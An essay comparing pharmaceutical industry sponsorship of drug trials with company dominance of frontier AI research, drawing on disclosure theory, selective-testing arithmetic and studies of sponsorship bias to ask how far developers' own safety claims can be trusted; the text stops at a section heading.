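# Does the concentration of frontier AI in a few companies undermine independent safety science? Evidence from medicine and from AI

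## How drug trials and frontier AI research came to depend on companies

Safety research is independent when nobody with a stake in the result controls the questions, methods, analysis or publication. In prescription drugs and artificial intelligence, anyone who wants to do such research now needs something that companies hold. Drug companies sponsor most of the large trials that decide whether a new medicine reaches patients. A few AI companies build the most capable models, and outsiders can test those companies' safety claims only on terms set by the companies and sometimes by governments.

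Companies had long paid for drug trials, but during the 1990s much of the work itself moved out of universities. Researchers have since spent decades measuring how company control affects the evidence. AI research shifted to companies later, mostly after 2010, and far fewer people have measured the effects. The evidence from medicine is therefore useful for thinking about AI, provided we account for the differences between the two fields.

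### Trials and sponsors, models and claims

A clinical trial gives groups of people different treatments, or gives one group none, and compares their outcomes. A randomised trial assigns people to the groups at random. With enough people, the groups will be similar in age, severity of illness and even factors nobody measured, so a difference in outcomes probably comes from the treatment.

Even in a randomised trial, somebody has to choose the comparator (the treatment, dose or placebo that the trial compares with the drug) and the outcomes, such as deaths or scores on a symptom questionnaire after six weeks. Often the sponsor makes these choices. The sponsor is the party that pays for a study and usually controls its design, data or publication. It can be a government agency, a university or a charity, but for a new drug it is generally the company that hopes to sell it.

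A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A developer that releases one usually makes a safety claim, a public statement that the model's risks are low or adequately controlled. The developer presents the supporting evidence in a system card, a document that reports the model's test results and safeguards at release. Testers give the model a long series of questions and tasks, some of them dangerous, and score its responses. These tests are very different from a drug trial, but as in a company-run trial, the party that gains from a good result does the testing and writes the report.

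### Drug trials leave the universities

Until the early 1990s, a company with a promising drug usually took it to an academic medical centre, which had the patients it needed and physicians who knew how to run a trial. The American Prospect (2001) put the academic share of industry-sponsored trials in 1991 at nearly 80%. In *Uneasy Alliance*, the physician Thomas Bodenheimer (2000) reported that academic centres' share of the industry's spending on trials fell from about 80% in 1991 to about 40% in 1998.

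Much of the rest went to commercial firms, such as contract research organisations, which run trials for a fee. These organisations recruit doctors, many of them in private practice, who enrol their own patients. They then check the doctors' records and give the sponsor a finished database. Bodenheimer attributed the move mostly to speed and cost. University ethics boards and contract offices were slow, and a drug earns nothing while it waits for approval, even as its patent runs down.

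These figures show a change in whom the companies hired. Companies were already paying for these trials in 1991, so the fall from 80% to 40% does not mean that company money pushed out public money. The American Prospect argued that academic investigators had held conflicts of interest in check because they were relatively disinterested. This seems plausible, since a professor's salary and reputation do not depend on the next contract, while a contract firm needs to keep its client. But this is an argument about incentives, and it cannot be tested with spending shares.

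Counting trials instead of money gives a rather different picture. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* (Gresham, Meinert and colleagues, 2022) analysed 274,043 trials that began between 2000 and 2020 and appear on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American public register. A company was the lead sponsor of 38% of the trials that started in 2006 and 22% of those that started in 2020. The number of trials led by companies rose from 3,558 to 4,918 between those years, but the number registered by universities, hospitals and other bodies grew faster, from 5,216 to 16,943.

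Much of that growth has little to do with new medicines. The share of registered trials in which a drug was the main intervention fell from 70% to 39% over the period, as trials of devices and behavioural programmes multiplied. Most trials are also small, with a median enrolment of 62 people among completed trials that began in 2020. So academic medicine kept doing plenty of research, but companies came to dominate the expensive trials needed to get a new drug approved, which matter most for the comparison with AI.

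### The contract decides who sees the data

A large drug trial runs at dozens or hundreds of hospitals. Each sends its patients' records to a central database, which the sponsor or its contractor often holds. An investigator at one hospital may have treated twenty of the trial's two thousand patients. Nobody can check the overall result from those twenty, even if the investigator is the published paper's first author.

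A Duke University team surveyed academic medical centres about data access in their trial agreements. Duke Health reported that at the median centre only 1% of agreements required that a multicentre trial's authors have independent access to all of its data. The figure was 50% for centres that coordinated a whole trial. Most agreements guaranteed access to a site's own records, but Robert Califf, one of the Duke researchers, warned that many investigators wrongly thought this was enough.

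Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco tested Remune, an experimental AIDS vaccine, for the company Immune Response, and the findings were negative. The company wanted to include its own statistical analyses in the paper. The researchers refused, and Immune Response withheld some of the data and demanded that they not publish. They published anyway, and in September 2000 the company filed a $7 million legal action against the university. The dispute ended only after the university countered that the contract allowed its researchers to publish.

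Sponsors' control over publication therefore depended heavily on contract wording that few readers of medical journals ever saw. *Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry* (Michelle Mello and colleagues, 2005) reports a survey of the administrators who negotiate these contracts, covering 107 of the 122 institutions approached. More than 85% of the administrators would refuse a clause that let the sponsor revise the manuscript or decide whether the results were published. They disagreed widely about other clauses.

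| Clause in the trial contract | Would allow | Would refuse | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sponsor may insert its own statistical analyses in the paper | 24% | 47% | 29% |
| The sponsor may draft the paper | 50% | 40% | 11% |
| The sponsor may bar investigators from sharing data with third parties after the trial | 41% | 34% | 24% |

Nearly every university, then, said it would not let a sponsor suppress results outright. Far fewer would stop a sponsor from writing the paper or limiting who else could see the data, and about a quarter would have accepted what the San Francisco researchers refused. Administrators reported these standards themselves, so practice may have been laxer. The survey also covers only universities, and by 2005 much of the industry's trial money was going to firms with no tradition of academic freedom.

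### People, computers and models move to AI companies

The scarce inputs in AI research are skilled researchers, computing power and data, whereas in medicine they are patients and physicians. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson traced who holds the AI inputs in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), and Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI research?* gives their main figures. Companies hired 21% of new AI PhDs in 2004 and nearly 70% in 2020, while the share in the life sciences stayed between roughly 30% and 40%. Industry built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Across 20 benchmarks, the standard tests of progress in AI, companies alone or with a university partner had the leading model 26% of the time in 2013 and 90% in 2022.

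Frontier AI research came to depend on companies mostly because they had more money to spend. In 2019 Google spent about $1.5 billion on DeepMind, its London AI laboratory, as much as US federal agencies outside defence allocated to AI research in 2021. By 2021, industry's image-recognition models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones. In recent years, Canada's public computing platform could meet only about a fifth of academic demand for the chips that train such models.

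Those figures are now old, but newer ones show the same trend. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models for 2025. Industry made 87 of them, universities made one, and collaborations and other bodies made the rest. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba account for 42. Epoch AI, the research group whose hand-picked list of notable models Stanford used, puts the private share of the world's AI computing capacity at 40% in 2019 and 80% in 2025. By its count, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

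Ownership of computing power is a poor guide to who trains frontier models. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the five, and Epoch AI points out that much of the world's AI computing power serves users other than the leading laboratories. The ownership figures do show which companies a university would have to pay for computing time.

The flow of people into industry seems to have levelled off, at least in computing as a whole. According to the Computing Research Association, industry took 60.4% of new American computing PhDs with known jobs in 2020 and 61.4% in 2025. These figures are not limited to AI, so they do not directly extend the AI series. How much researchers publish after they move may matter more than how many move. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compares researchers whose papers a leading conference accepted with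 similar researchers whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top firm within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points, and those who moved published less afterwards. The estimated loss is about 1,000 public AI papers a year. *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a 2026 working paper that tracks 42,000 AI researchers through US census records, also finds that people who join industry publish less and patent more.

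A thousand papers is under half a percent of the roughly 258,000 AI publications that Stanford HAI counted for 2024, though these are papers by people the top firms particularly wanted. Universities wrote 68.1% of that year's total and industry 11.5%. The number of industry papers among the hundred most cited fell from 17 for 2021 to six for 2024. These numbers do not show a collapse in academic AI research.

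The main thing academics lack is access to the models themselves. Developers increasingly offer their models through an API, which lets an outsider's program send requests and receive answers while the model stays on the company's computers. This was the most common form of release in 2025, covering 45 of the 95 notable models. Developers do still release open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download, run and study, and these allow much closer inspection. But developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 models, and they did not disclose even the size of several of the most expensive ones. Stanford HAI also found that developers' transparency fell in 2025 after improving the year before.

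Thompson contrasts AI with medicine. According to Eastwood's *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, he sees a sensible division of labour in pharmaceuticals, where universities find new drug targets at reasonable cost and companies have the resources for clinical trials. AI research is harder to divide this way because new work has to build on the whole of an existing model, and companies own the models. Thompson was talking about innovation, and the drug industry's arrangement may well work for that. But it is awkward for safety, because clinical trials test whether a drug harms patients, and the company selling the drug is left to run them.

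### What the companies' papers are about

Control over a field can affect which topics researchers study, well before anyone skews a result. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). They used a keyword search and then a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 academic and 383 corporate. A language model then sorted each paper into one of eight topics based on its title and abstract. For most of the analysis, they divided credit for each paper among institutions according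 to their share of its authors, so that joint papers did not count twice.

The universities wrote more papers than the companies, but corporate papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for academic ones. On safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations than any of the six universities. Corporate safety work focused mostly on testing and evaluation and on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people intend. Academics had come to do most of the research on ethics and bias.

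Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-risk uses and harms, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and false statements. About 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic ones matched. They conclude that companies "severely neglect" the risks that appear once a product is in use, but the gap is too small to support so strong a claim, and the academic share is also low. The counts by topic are more informative. The universities' total output was a little over twice the companies', but they produced 53 papers on medical contexts to the companies' nine, and 53 on misinformation to the companies' eight. On factual and coding errors, the companies wrote 24 papers to the universities' 28, a larger share of their total output. Customers complain about errors, so it would not be surprising if companies studied the failures that cost them business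 and neglected some of the others.

Two other figures from the same data complicate the picture of corporate neglect. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'. Strauss and colleagues also found that only between 15% and 35% of the testing work dealt with products already in use, and that this work was split roughly evenly between the two groups.

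The method is also rough. The keyword search misses papers that use other terms, and the sorting relied on models made by one of the companies under study. The data exclude system cards, where developers publish much of their safety evidence. They also accidentally omit an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, so the true citation gap is probably wider than the published one.

In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) analyzed 58,687 papers from the archive of the main scholarly association for natural language processing, the branch of computing that produced today's chatbots. They used name patterns ("GmbH", "Corporation", "OpenAI") to label each author's employer, and counted a conflict of interest wherever at least one author listed a company. By this definition, 27.65% of the papers had one. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002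 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022, and was still above a third in 2024. It was highest at the most prestigious conferences, with 35% at EMNLP, one of the field's two leading meetings, compared with 18% at workshops.

It is unclear how much company control that implies. Only 1,574 of the papers, under 3%, came from company authors alone, so the typical case is a university team with an industry co-author, perhaps a student on an internship. The count misses academics who take a company's grant or consulting fee but list only a university. Nobody can correct this from the papers themselves, because the association does not require authors to declare their interests, though many of them have to do so whenever they publish in an academic journal.

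### Four things a company can control

"Industry influence" covers several different powers, and a company can have one without the others.

| What a company can control | In a drug trial | With a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| The questions | Which drugs and which patients get a trial at all | Which risks get tests, staff and computing time |
| The study design | The comparator, the dose, the length, the outcomes | The test tasks, how hard testers push the model to misbehave, the pass mark |
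| Access to the product and data | Supplies of an unapproved drug; the central database | The model, its inner workings, its training data, the logs of its use |
| Publication | Contract clauses on drafting, data sharing and release | The contents of the system card; approval rights over some outsiders' papers |

Immune Response failed to control publication but still did damage because it held the data. An academic team that studies a commercial model through an API is in a similar position. It chooses its own question, designs its own tests and publishes when it likes, but the developer can change or withdraw the model, as has happened with some restricted models. The team also cannot see how millions of people use the product, because the company keeps the logs. According to Strauss and colleagues, formal partnerships with developers offer very limited access and usually require the company's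 approval to publish.

The counts cover different aspects of control, so they do not add up to a single measure of it. The surveys by Duke and by Mello and colleagues cover data and publication. Strauss and colleagues measured which questions researchers studied, but only in published work. Stanford's figures on how developers release their models cover access. Hardly any of these figures describe study design. This is a gap, because a sponsor who chooses a weak comparator or an easy test can get a favourable answer without hiding anything.

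### Drug makers answer to a regulator before they sell

The main difference between the fields is that a drug company cannot sell a new drug until a regulator approves it. The US Food and Drug Administration can require the company to prove that the drug is safe, and for decades it has usually required clinical trials showing that the drug works. Strauss and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI development had no equivalent of the independent testing and mandatory disclosure found in pharmaceuticals.

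The FDA does no drug testing of its own and depends on the industry for virtually all of its clinical data, as The American Prospect noted in 2001. But it can require companies to produce that data, and it reviews the data itself. A drug company may design a trial to favor its product, but it has to run one and give the results to officials who can refuse approval. An AI developer with no such regulator can decide for itself whether to test for a given danger, when to stop testing and how much to disclose.

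Not needing approval could make an AI developer's testing more or less honest. Approval is worth a great deal of money to a drug company, which gives it a strong motive to make a trial come out well. A developer that doesn't need approval has less to gain from any one good result, but it can also keep unwelcome results private. The ability to withhold results seems to matter more for AI, because developers still want to reassure customers, investors and governments, and have much more freedom in choosing how.

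### Why a large industry share does not prove bias

Bosten and Kleinberg note that a conflict of interest does not mean that anyone acted on it, and the same caution applies to every count above. Companies may write a third of the papers at the best conferences because they hire excellent researchers and give them large amounts of computing power. Their safety papers may draw more citations because they are better, or because only their authors could examine the newest models. Any of these explanations would produce the same percentages as a deliberate effort to steer the field.

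Finding bias requires comparing company-funded studies with other studies of the same question, or a developer's tests with an outsider's tests of the same model. Medicine has many comparisons of the first kind, linking sponsorship to trial results, because a hospital or a government agency can sponsor a trial of a drug that a company also tested. Such pairs are harder to find for frontier models, since a developer may be the only party able to run a particular test. The counts can help identify where this is the case.

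Companies' share of research does not measure how reliable the evidence is. Their share of newly registered drug trials fell by about two-fifths between 2006 and 2020, but that alone does not show that the evidence on drugs became more reliable by the same proportion.

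## Theory and experiments on believing a source with a stake in the result

A company can mislead people about its product without saying anything false. It can run several honest tests and publish only the best one, or run one test and publish it only if the result is good. Every published number is correct, but a reader who takes it at face value will be too optimistic. Economists have worked out how much a sensible reader should discount such reports. In experiments, real readers often discount them by a different amount.

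### One pass out of one, or one out of five

Suppose 20% of new frontier models are unsafe in a particular way. Safe models pass a test for the problem 95% of the time, and unsafe models pass it 30% of the time, perhaps because the test happens to miss the tasks on which the model misbehaves. These numbers are made up, but the reasoning is the same with others.

If 200 of 1,000 models are unsafe, and each developer announces one test in advance and runs it once, then 60 of the unsafe models pass (30% of 200) and so do 760 of the safe ones (95% of 800). Of the 820 models that pass, 60 are unsafe, so a pass lowers the chance that a model is unsafe from 20% to about 7%.

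Now suppose each developer can run up to five independent versions of the test and show only a pass. An unsafe model fails any one version 70% of the time, but it fails all five only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The other 83% of unsafe models, about 166, have a pass to show, as do practically all the safe models.

| Testing rule | Unsafe models with a pass to show | Safe models with a pass to show | Chance that a model with a pass is unsafe |
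|---|---|---|---|
| One test, announced in advance | 60 of 200 | 760 of 800 | 60 in 820, about 7% |
| Up to five versions, only a pass shown | 166 of 200 | 800 of 800 | 166 in 966, about 17% |

A reader who assumes there was only one test will put the chance that the model is unsafe at 7%, when the correct figure is 17%. With ten versions it would be 19.5%, and the pass would be almost no evidence of safety. Running more tests would help the reader if the developer published all five results. Five passes would put the chance of an unsafe model below 0.1%, while three passes and two failures would put it at about 61%.

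The example assumes that the five versions of the test are independent, so an unsafe model gets a fresh 30% chance each time. If all five always gave the same result, the developer would gain nothing by repeating the test, and the figure would stay at 7%. Real tests of the same danger probably fall between these two cases.

### Why silence should count as bad news

Readers who know that a company has a stake in the result can draw conclusions from what it leaves out. Two economists argued in 1981 that such inferences should push companies to publish everything.

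Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with a box of between 0 and 100 apples. The seller can be vague or say nothing but cannot lie, and buyers know that the seller has counted. A seller with a full box will say so, because it fetches the best price. Buyers can then assume that a silent seller has at most 99 apples, so a seller with 99 also does better by speaking up, and the same reasoning repeats down to one apple. Buyers should therefore take silence to mean that the box is empty, and "at least six" to mean exactly six.

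Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any of several facts about a product but cannot misstate them. Buyers assume the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman does best to reveal everything that matters to the purchase. The same logic applies to the example above, where 140 of the 180 models that would fail a single announced test are unsafe. A customer who knows that the developer ran the test but hears no result should put the chance of an unsafe model at 78%, the same as if the developer had published the failure.

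If this always held, a law against lying would make it unnecessary to require companies to disclose bad results. But the argument needs strong assumptions. In Grossman's model, buyers know that the seller knows the number of apples. In Milgrom's model, buyers can in effect check a statement like "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom suggested, but did not pursue, a version in which buyers cannot verify how many facts the salesman has.

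Milgrom looked at buyers who can take in only a few facts. The salesman shows them the most favourable facts, no matter how suspicious the buyers are. Somebody who reads only the summary of a long system card is in much the same position.

### When nobody knows whether the evidence exists

Company managers often withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered two theories of why. One is that investors cannot be sure the manager has a forecast. A silent manager may have bad news or no news, and because investors cannot tell which, they cannot assume the worst whenever a manager is silent. Managers with bad news can therefore keep it to themselves.

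This makes a large difference in the example. Suppose that only half the developers run the test, that whether they do so has nothing to do with safety, and that they publish only passes. Of the 200 unsafe models, 100 go untested and 70 fail, so 170 developers stay silent. Of the 800 safe models, 400 go untested and 20 fail, so another 420 developers stay silent. A customer who hears nothing should put the chance that the model is unsafe at 170 in 590, or 29%. When a developer's model has failed, even a customer who reasons perfectly will therefore put that chance at 29% instead of 78%.

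Trial registration, which means entering a trial and its planned outcomes in a public register before the trial begins, is meant to address this gap. Readers can then see that a trial exists, so if no result appears they can stop giving the sponsor the benefit of the doubt, and the 29% goes back up to 78%. A register also shows how many tests there were, which accounts for the difference between 7% and 17%. How well registration has worked in medicine is an empirical question, but in theory it requires sponsors to register before they know the result and readers to check the register.

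AI developers could break the first condition much more easily than drug companies could. It is hard to enrol two thousand patients in secret, but a developer can often run a test privately on its own computers, see how the model does, and only then register the test. A register of AI tests would therefore need a way to show that each test was registered before it was run.

### Choosing the sample as well as the result

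Researchers have other ways to tilt a study besides choosing which results to publish. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017) analysed three of them mathematically in *Persuasion Bias in Science*. A researcher might run the trial where the treatment works best, put healthier people in the treatment group, or run two trials and report the better one.

The first can happen on a very large scale. Di Tillio and colleagues describe work by the economist Hunt Allcott on 111 randomised trials of an American energy-saving programme, covering more than eight million people. A company ran the trials with local utilities, and the early ones tended to be at sites where the programme saved a lot of energy. Later sites saved less, so despite the huge sample, the early results were not a good guide to the rest of the country. An example of the second is doctors holding sealed envelopes up to the light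 to find out which treatment the next patient would get. Trials with poorly concealed allocation reported effects about 40% larger than properly randomised ones.

In the mathematical model, the researcher always wants approval, while the evaluator, such as a regulator, wants to approve only if the expected benefit exceeds a threshold. The evaluator knows that the researcher may cheat and allows for it. In the version with two trials at two sites, each patient starts with a health score of 0 or 1, and the treatment either adds 1 point for everyone at a site or has no effect there.

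Suppose all these chances are even. An honest single trial gives the top score of 2 a quarter of the time, and the evaluator then expects an average benefit of 0.75 across both sites. A researcher who hides the worse of two trials can show a 2 about 44% of the time, but an evaluator who allows for this expects a benefit of only 0.71. If the threshold for approval is 0.73, the evaluator would approve after a 2 from an honest trial, but would not approve after any score from a researcher who hides the worse trial.

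Being able to cheat leaves the researcher worse off. Di Tillio and colleagues call this a credibility crisis, and point out that both sides would gain from strict procedures that make cheating impossible. They think randomisation grew out of disputes between people who did not trust each other. In a challenge printed in 1662, Jan Baptist van Helmont proposed that he and his rivals divide 200 or 500 poor patients by lot, treat them by their own methods, and count the funerals, with each side staking 300 florins.

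But selection can sometimes help the evaluator. If the better of two trials gives the lowest possible score, the treatment must have failed at both sites, which is more than one honest trial could show. Likewise, a model that cannot pass any of five versions of a test is almost certainly unsafe. This is useful to an evaluator who leans towards approval and mainly needs to know when to say no.

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) compares a random sample with an equally large sample of the best results from a bigger pool. When the random variation follows a bell curve, the best results are more informative to an evaluator who knows the size of the pool. With some other distributions, they are less informative. Not knowing the size of the pool tends to make the evaluator worse off. Requiring AI developers to report how many tests they ran might therefore do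 more good than telling them which results to show.

### Do people distrust selection and silence enough?

All these results apply to readers who reason correctly from the other side's motives. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2019) tested a simplified version of the model on people in a laboratory. Each "researcher" chose which of two sites to use for a trial, sometimes after learning whether the treatment worked at one of them. The treatment had an even chance of working at each site, so this inside information should raise the chance of a good result from 50% to 75% and lower the average benefit that a good result implies from 0.75 to 0.67.

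The researchers mostly chose as the theory predicts, running the trial at the known site if the news was good and at the other if it was bad. The evaluators' decisions differed significantly from the theory, although they shifted in roughly the predicted direction between set-ups. Inside information should sometimes hurt the researcher, according to the theory, but in the laboratory the researchers always gained from it. Evaluators lost when they leaned against approval, as a cautious regulator would.

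Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the disclosure argument more directly. One player, the sender, could reveal private information or say nothing, and the other, the receiver, had to judge what silence meant. According to Grossman and Milgrom, senders should reveal almost everything. Instead, they revealed good information and withheld bad. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would respond were accurate on average, so they had good reason to withhold bad information.

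The need for feedback is a bad sign for safety claims. A customer who trusts a developer's silence about a rare danger may not find out for years, if ever, that the silence meant bad news, while a player in a laboratory game can find out within minutes. This also limits what registration can achieve, because it helps only if a missing result makes somebody suspicious.

### Telling readers about the conflict

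A much cheaper remedy is to tell readers who paid, but this can backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, volunteers guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it close up. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high. Those rewarded for high guesses gave higher figures when the volunteers knew about this incentive than when they did not. The volunteers discounted the advice, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may have exaggerated more to offset the discount they expected, or may have felt freer to exaggerate once the volunteers had been warned.

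Readers of medical research usually see a finished paper, so disclosure can change only how they respond to its findings. In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) gave American internists short summaries of invented trials of three invented drugs. The researchers randomly varied each trial's rigour (high, medium or low) and its stated funder (a drug company, the National Institutes of Health or none). More rigorous trials made the doctors much more confident in the results. Company funding made them less confident in the results, less likely to consider the trial rigorous, and less willing to prescribe the drug.

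NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) notes that the 269 participants knew the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosure. Each participant also read three summaries, which made it easy to compare funders. Both features could have made doctors look more sceptical than they are at work.

In two later experiments, the doctors were not told the purpose and each read only one summary. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014), 354 French general practitioners each read a summary of one of 75 real company-funded trials, all with favourable conclusions. A third saw no mention of funding, a third saw the company's name, and a third saw both the company's name and the trial authors' financial ties. On a scale from 0 to 10, confidence was 0.2 points higher among doctors who saw only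 the company's name than among those who saw neither, and 0.4 points lower among those who saw both. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the researchers had planned the trial to detect only a large effect, and the results are compatible with a drop of as much as 1.3 points from disclosing both.

*The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019) analysed answers from 393 Dutch psychiatrists who read a summary about an invented antipsychotic. On average, they rated its credibility 4.64 out of 10 when it disclosed company funding and 4.76 when it did not. They gave an average of 8.0 out of 10 to the statement that a drug company can influence study results, but did not apply this to the summary they read. They rated the version in which the new drug beat the old one 0.81 points less credible than the version in which it did not.

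The three studies suggest that doctors distrust company funding when something draws their attention to it and mostly overlook it otherwise. This explanation is a guess, because the samples also differ in country and specialty. Someone reading many summaries at work is probably closer to the French and Dutch set-up.

### How much distrust is right

Too much distrust also leads to mistakes. In the example above, a hospital that uses an AI model only if the chance that it is unsafe is below 10% should accept a model that passed the one announced test (7%) and refuse one whose pass may be the best of five (17%). If the hospital cannot tell the two apart and treats every pass as the best of five, it turns away 760 safe models to avoid 60 unsafe ones when developers test honestly. If it trusts every pass when developers do not test honestly, it accepts 166 unsafe models.

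Aaron Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that doctors had discounted company-funded trials by similar amounts whether their quality was high or low. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012) reports that this worried the research team, who thought a trial's rigour should matter more than its funder. A large, well-run trial can save lives only if doctors act on it, and companies pay for many large trials. The NEJM commentary argued instead that the doctors' scepticism was justified.

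Both positions are partly right. Rigour in a published trial does not protect against selection, because the company may have run five trials and published only one. Discounting company research regardless of its visible quality is therefore less irrational than it looks. But the discount should shrink when there is good evidence that nothing is missing, such as a register entry made before the trial began. A single discount for all company research does not reward careful sponsors for providing that evidence. The right size of the discount depends on how much company-funded results differ from others, which these experiments cannot measure.

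### Who believes AI companies

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. The study was about research on human participants, but several interviewees raised the credibility of company research. A policy manager at a European non-profit said that much of the evidence comes from companies with a business reason to make their models look robust. The manager thought people wrongly assume that the companies must know what they are talking about because they employ the best scientists. Two academics also doubted the rigour or neutrality of company work, and an industry researcher was among those worried about commercial influence on the field.

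One doctoral student suggested that people in AI safety may look down on academic work because they think much of the good research has come from elsewhere. That would be the reverse of medicine, where the National Institutes of Health won more confidence than the drug companies. If these interviewees are right, some readers in AI may give extra credit to the party with the most to gain.

This evidence is thin. Only one of the 17 interviewees worked in industry, and about 71% of survey respondents were academics, who have their own reasons to dislike company research. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that industry researchers were underrepresented. What people say in interviews about company research in general may also differ from how they judge a particular study. The Dutch psychiatrists expressed strong scepticism about drug companies just after failing to mark down a company-funded trial.

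None of the experiments described above used an AI safety claim, so applying them to system cards is an extrapolation. It may be a poor one in one respect, because readers can easily see that a system card comes from the developer, while a doctor can miss a line about funding at the bottom of a summary. Disclosure could matter more for external evaluators, the outside organisations that test models or review safety claims, since readers may not know who pays them or what they had to agree to. Researchers could adapt Kesselheim's design quite easily by giving readers the same test results and randomly varying whether the named source is the developer, a paid evaluator or a government institute.

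## Statistical comparisons of company-funded and other drug trials

Since the mid-1990s, hundreds of studies have compared the results of company-funded drug trials with those of other trials. Most find that trials paid for by a drug's manufacturer favour the drug more often than other trials do. The reason is harder to establish, because a company that was good at picking effective drugs would also get more favourable results.

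### Sorting trials by who paid

*Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo, 2021) describes the usual method. Researchers gather the published trials of one class of drugs, or in one area of medicine, and use the funding statements to separate company-funded trials from the rest. They then count how many trials in each group favoured the product. They often count results and conclusions separately, because a paper can recommend a drug despite poor results.

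The risk ratio is the share of company-funded trials that favour the product divided by the share of other trials that do. If 60% of company-funded trials and 50% of the others favour the product, the ratio is 1.2. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratio's 95% confidence interval is roughly the range of true values that fit the data.

The main summary of this work is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an international organisation that assesses medical evidence. It includes 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials of drugs and medical devices.

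| Company-funded studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

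Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy, low for conclusions and very low for harms. The confidence interval for harms is so wide that company-funded studies could be anywhere from a third less likely than others to report favourable results to nearly three times as likely. The review therefore provides very little evidence on safety, which matters most for the comparison with AI.

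*How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* (Fugh-Berman, 2013) describes laboratory research, rather than trials, on whether certain anaemia drugs could make tumours grow. Of 34 studies by scientists without manufacturers' funding, 32 found that the drugs set off signals in cells that could promote cancer. None of the ten researchers funded or employed by manufacturers reported such signals.

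The Cochrane review is getting old, since its searches ended in 2015. The journal version, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2018), has the same 75 papers and the same figures. Cochrane was still showing the 2017 version in August 2026.

### The most cited trials

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined the 600 most cited trials from those years. Companies were the only funders of 303 trials and shared the funding of another 106. The conclusions favoured the sponsor's product in 279 (92%) of the trials funded only by companies and 85 (80%) of those with shared funding.

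This comparison is between trials with more and less company funding. It has no independent group, because Siena and colleagues did not record whether a trial favoured its sponsor if the trial had no company funding. They also defined "favourable" broadly, for example by counting trials in which the drug worked in only a subgroup of patients.

Choosing trials by citations makes both percentages hard to interpret. A trial that shows a new treatment works can change what doctors do, and other researchers cite it for years, but they may soon forget a trial that fails. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of all trials succeed, and that 10% of the successes but only 2% of the failures become highly cited. Out of 1,000 trials, 60 successes and 8 failures would be highly cited, so successes would make up 88% of the highly cited trials, compared with 60% of all trials.

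The selection could also create a gap in success rates between the two groups. Companies employ thousands of prominent doctors to give talks about recent research, according to Sismondo. If such promotion made 18% of the successful company-only trials famous instead of 10%, the success rate on the list would rise to 93% for those trials and stay at 88% for the others, even if both groups had the same success rate overall. The selection could also hide a real gap if companies promoted their disappointing trials heavily enough to get them onto the list. The study is better evidence about the trials that doctors hear about than about how funding affects trials in general.

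Conclusions favoured the sponsor in 93% of the trials that only company statisticians analysed and in 87% of the rest, a difference that chance could explain. The difference between study designs was larger. Conclusions favoured the sponsor in 98% of the company-funded trials that did not assign patients to treatments at random, compared with 86% of those that did.

### Why the usual quality checks find nothing wrong

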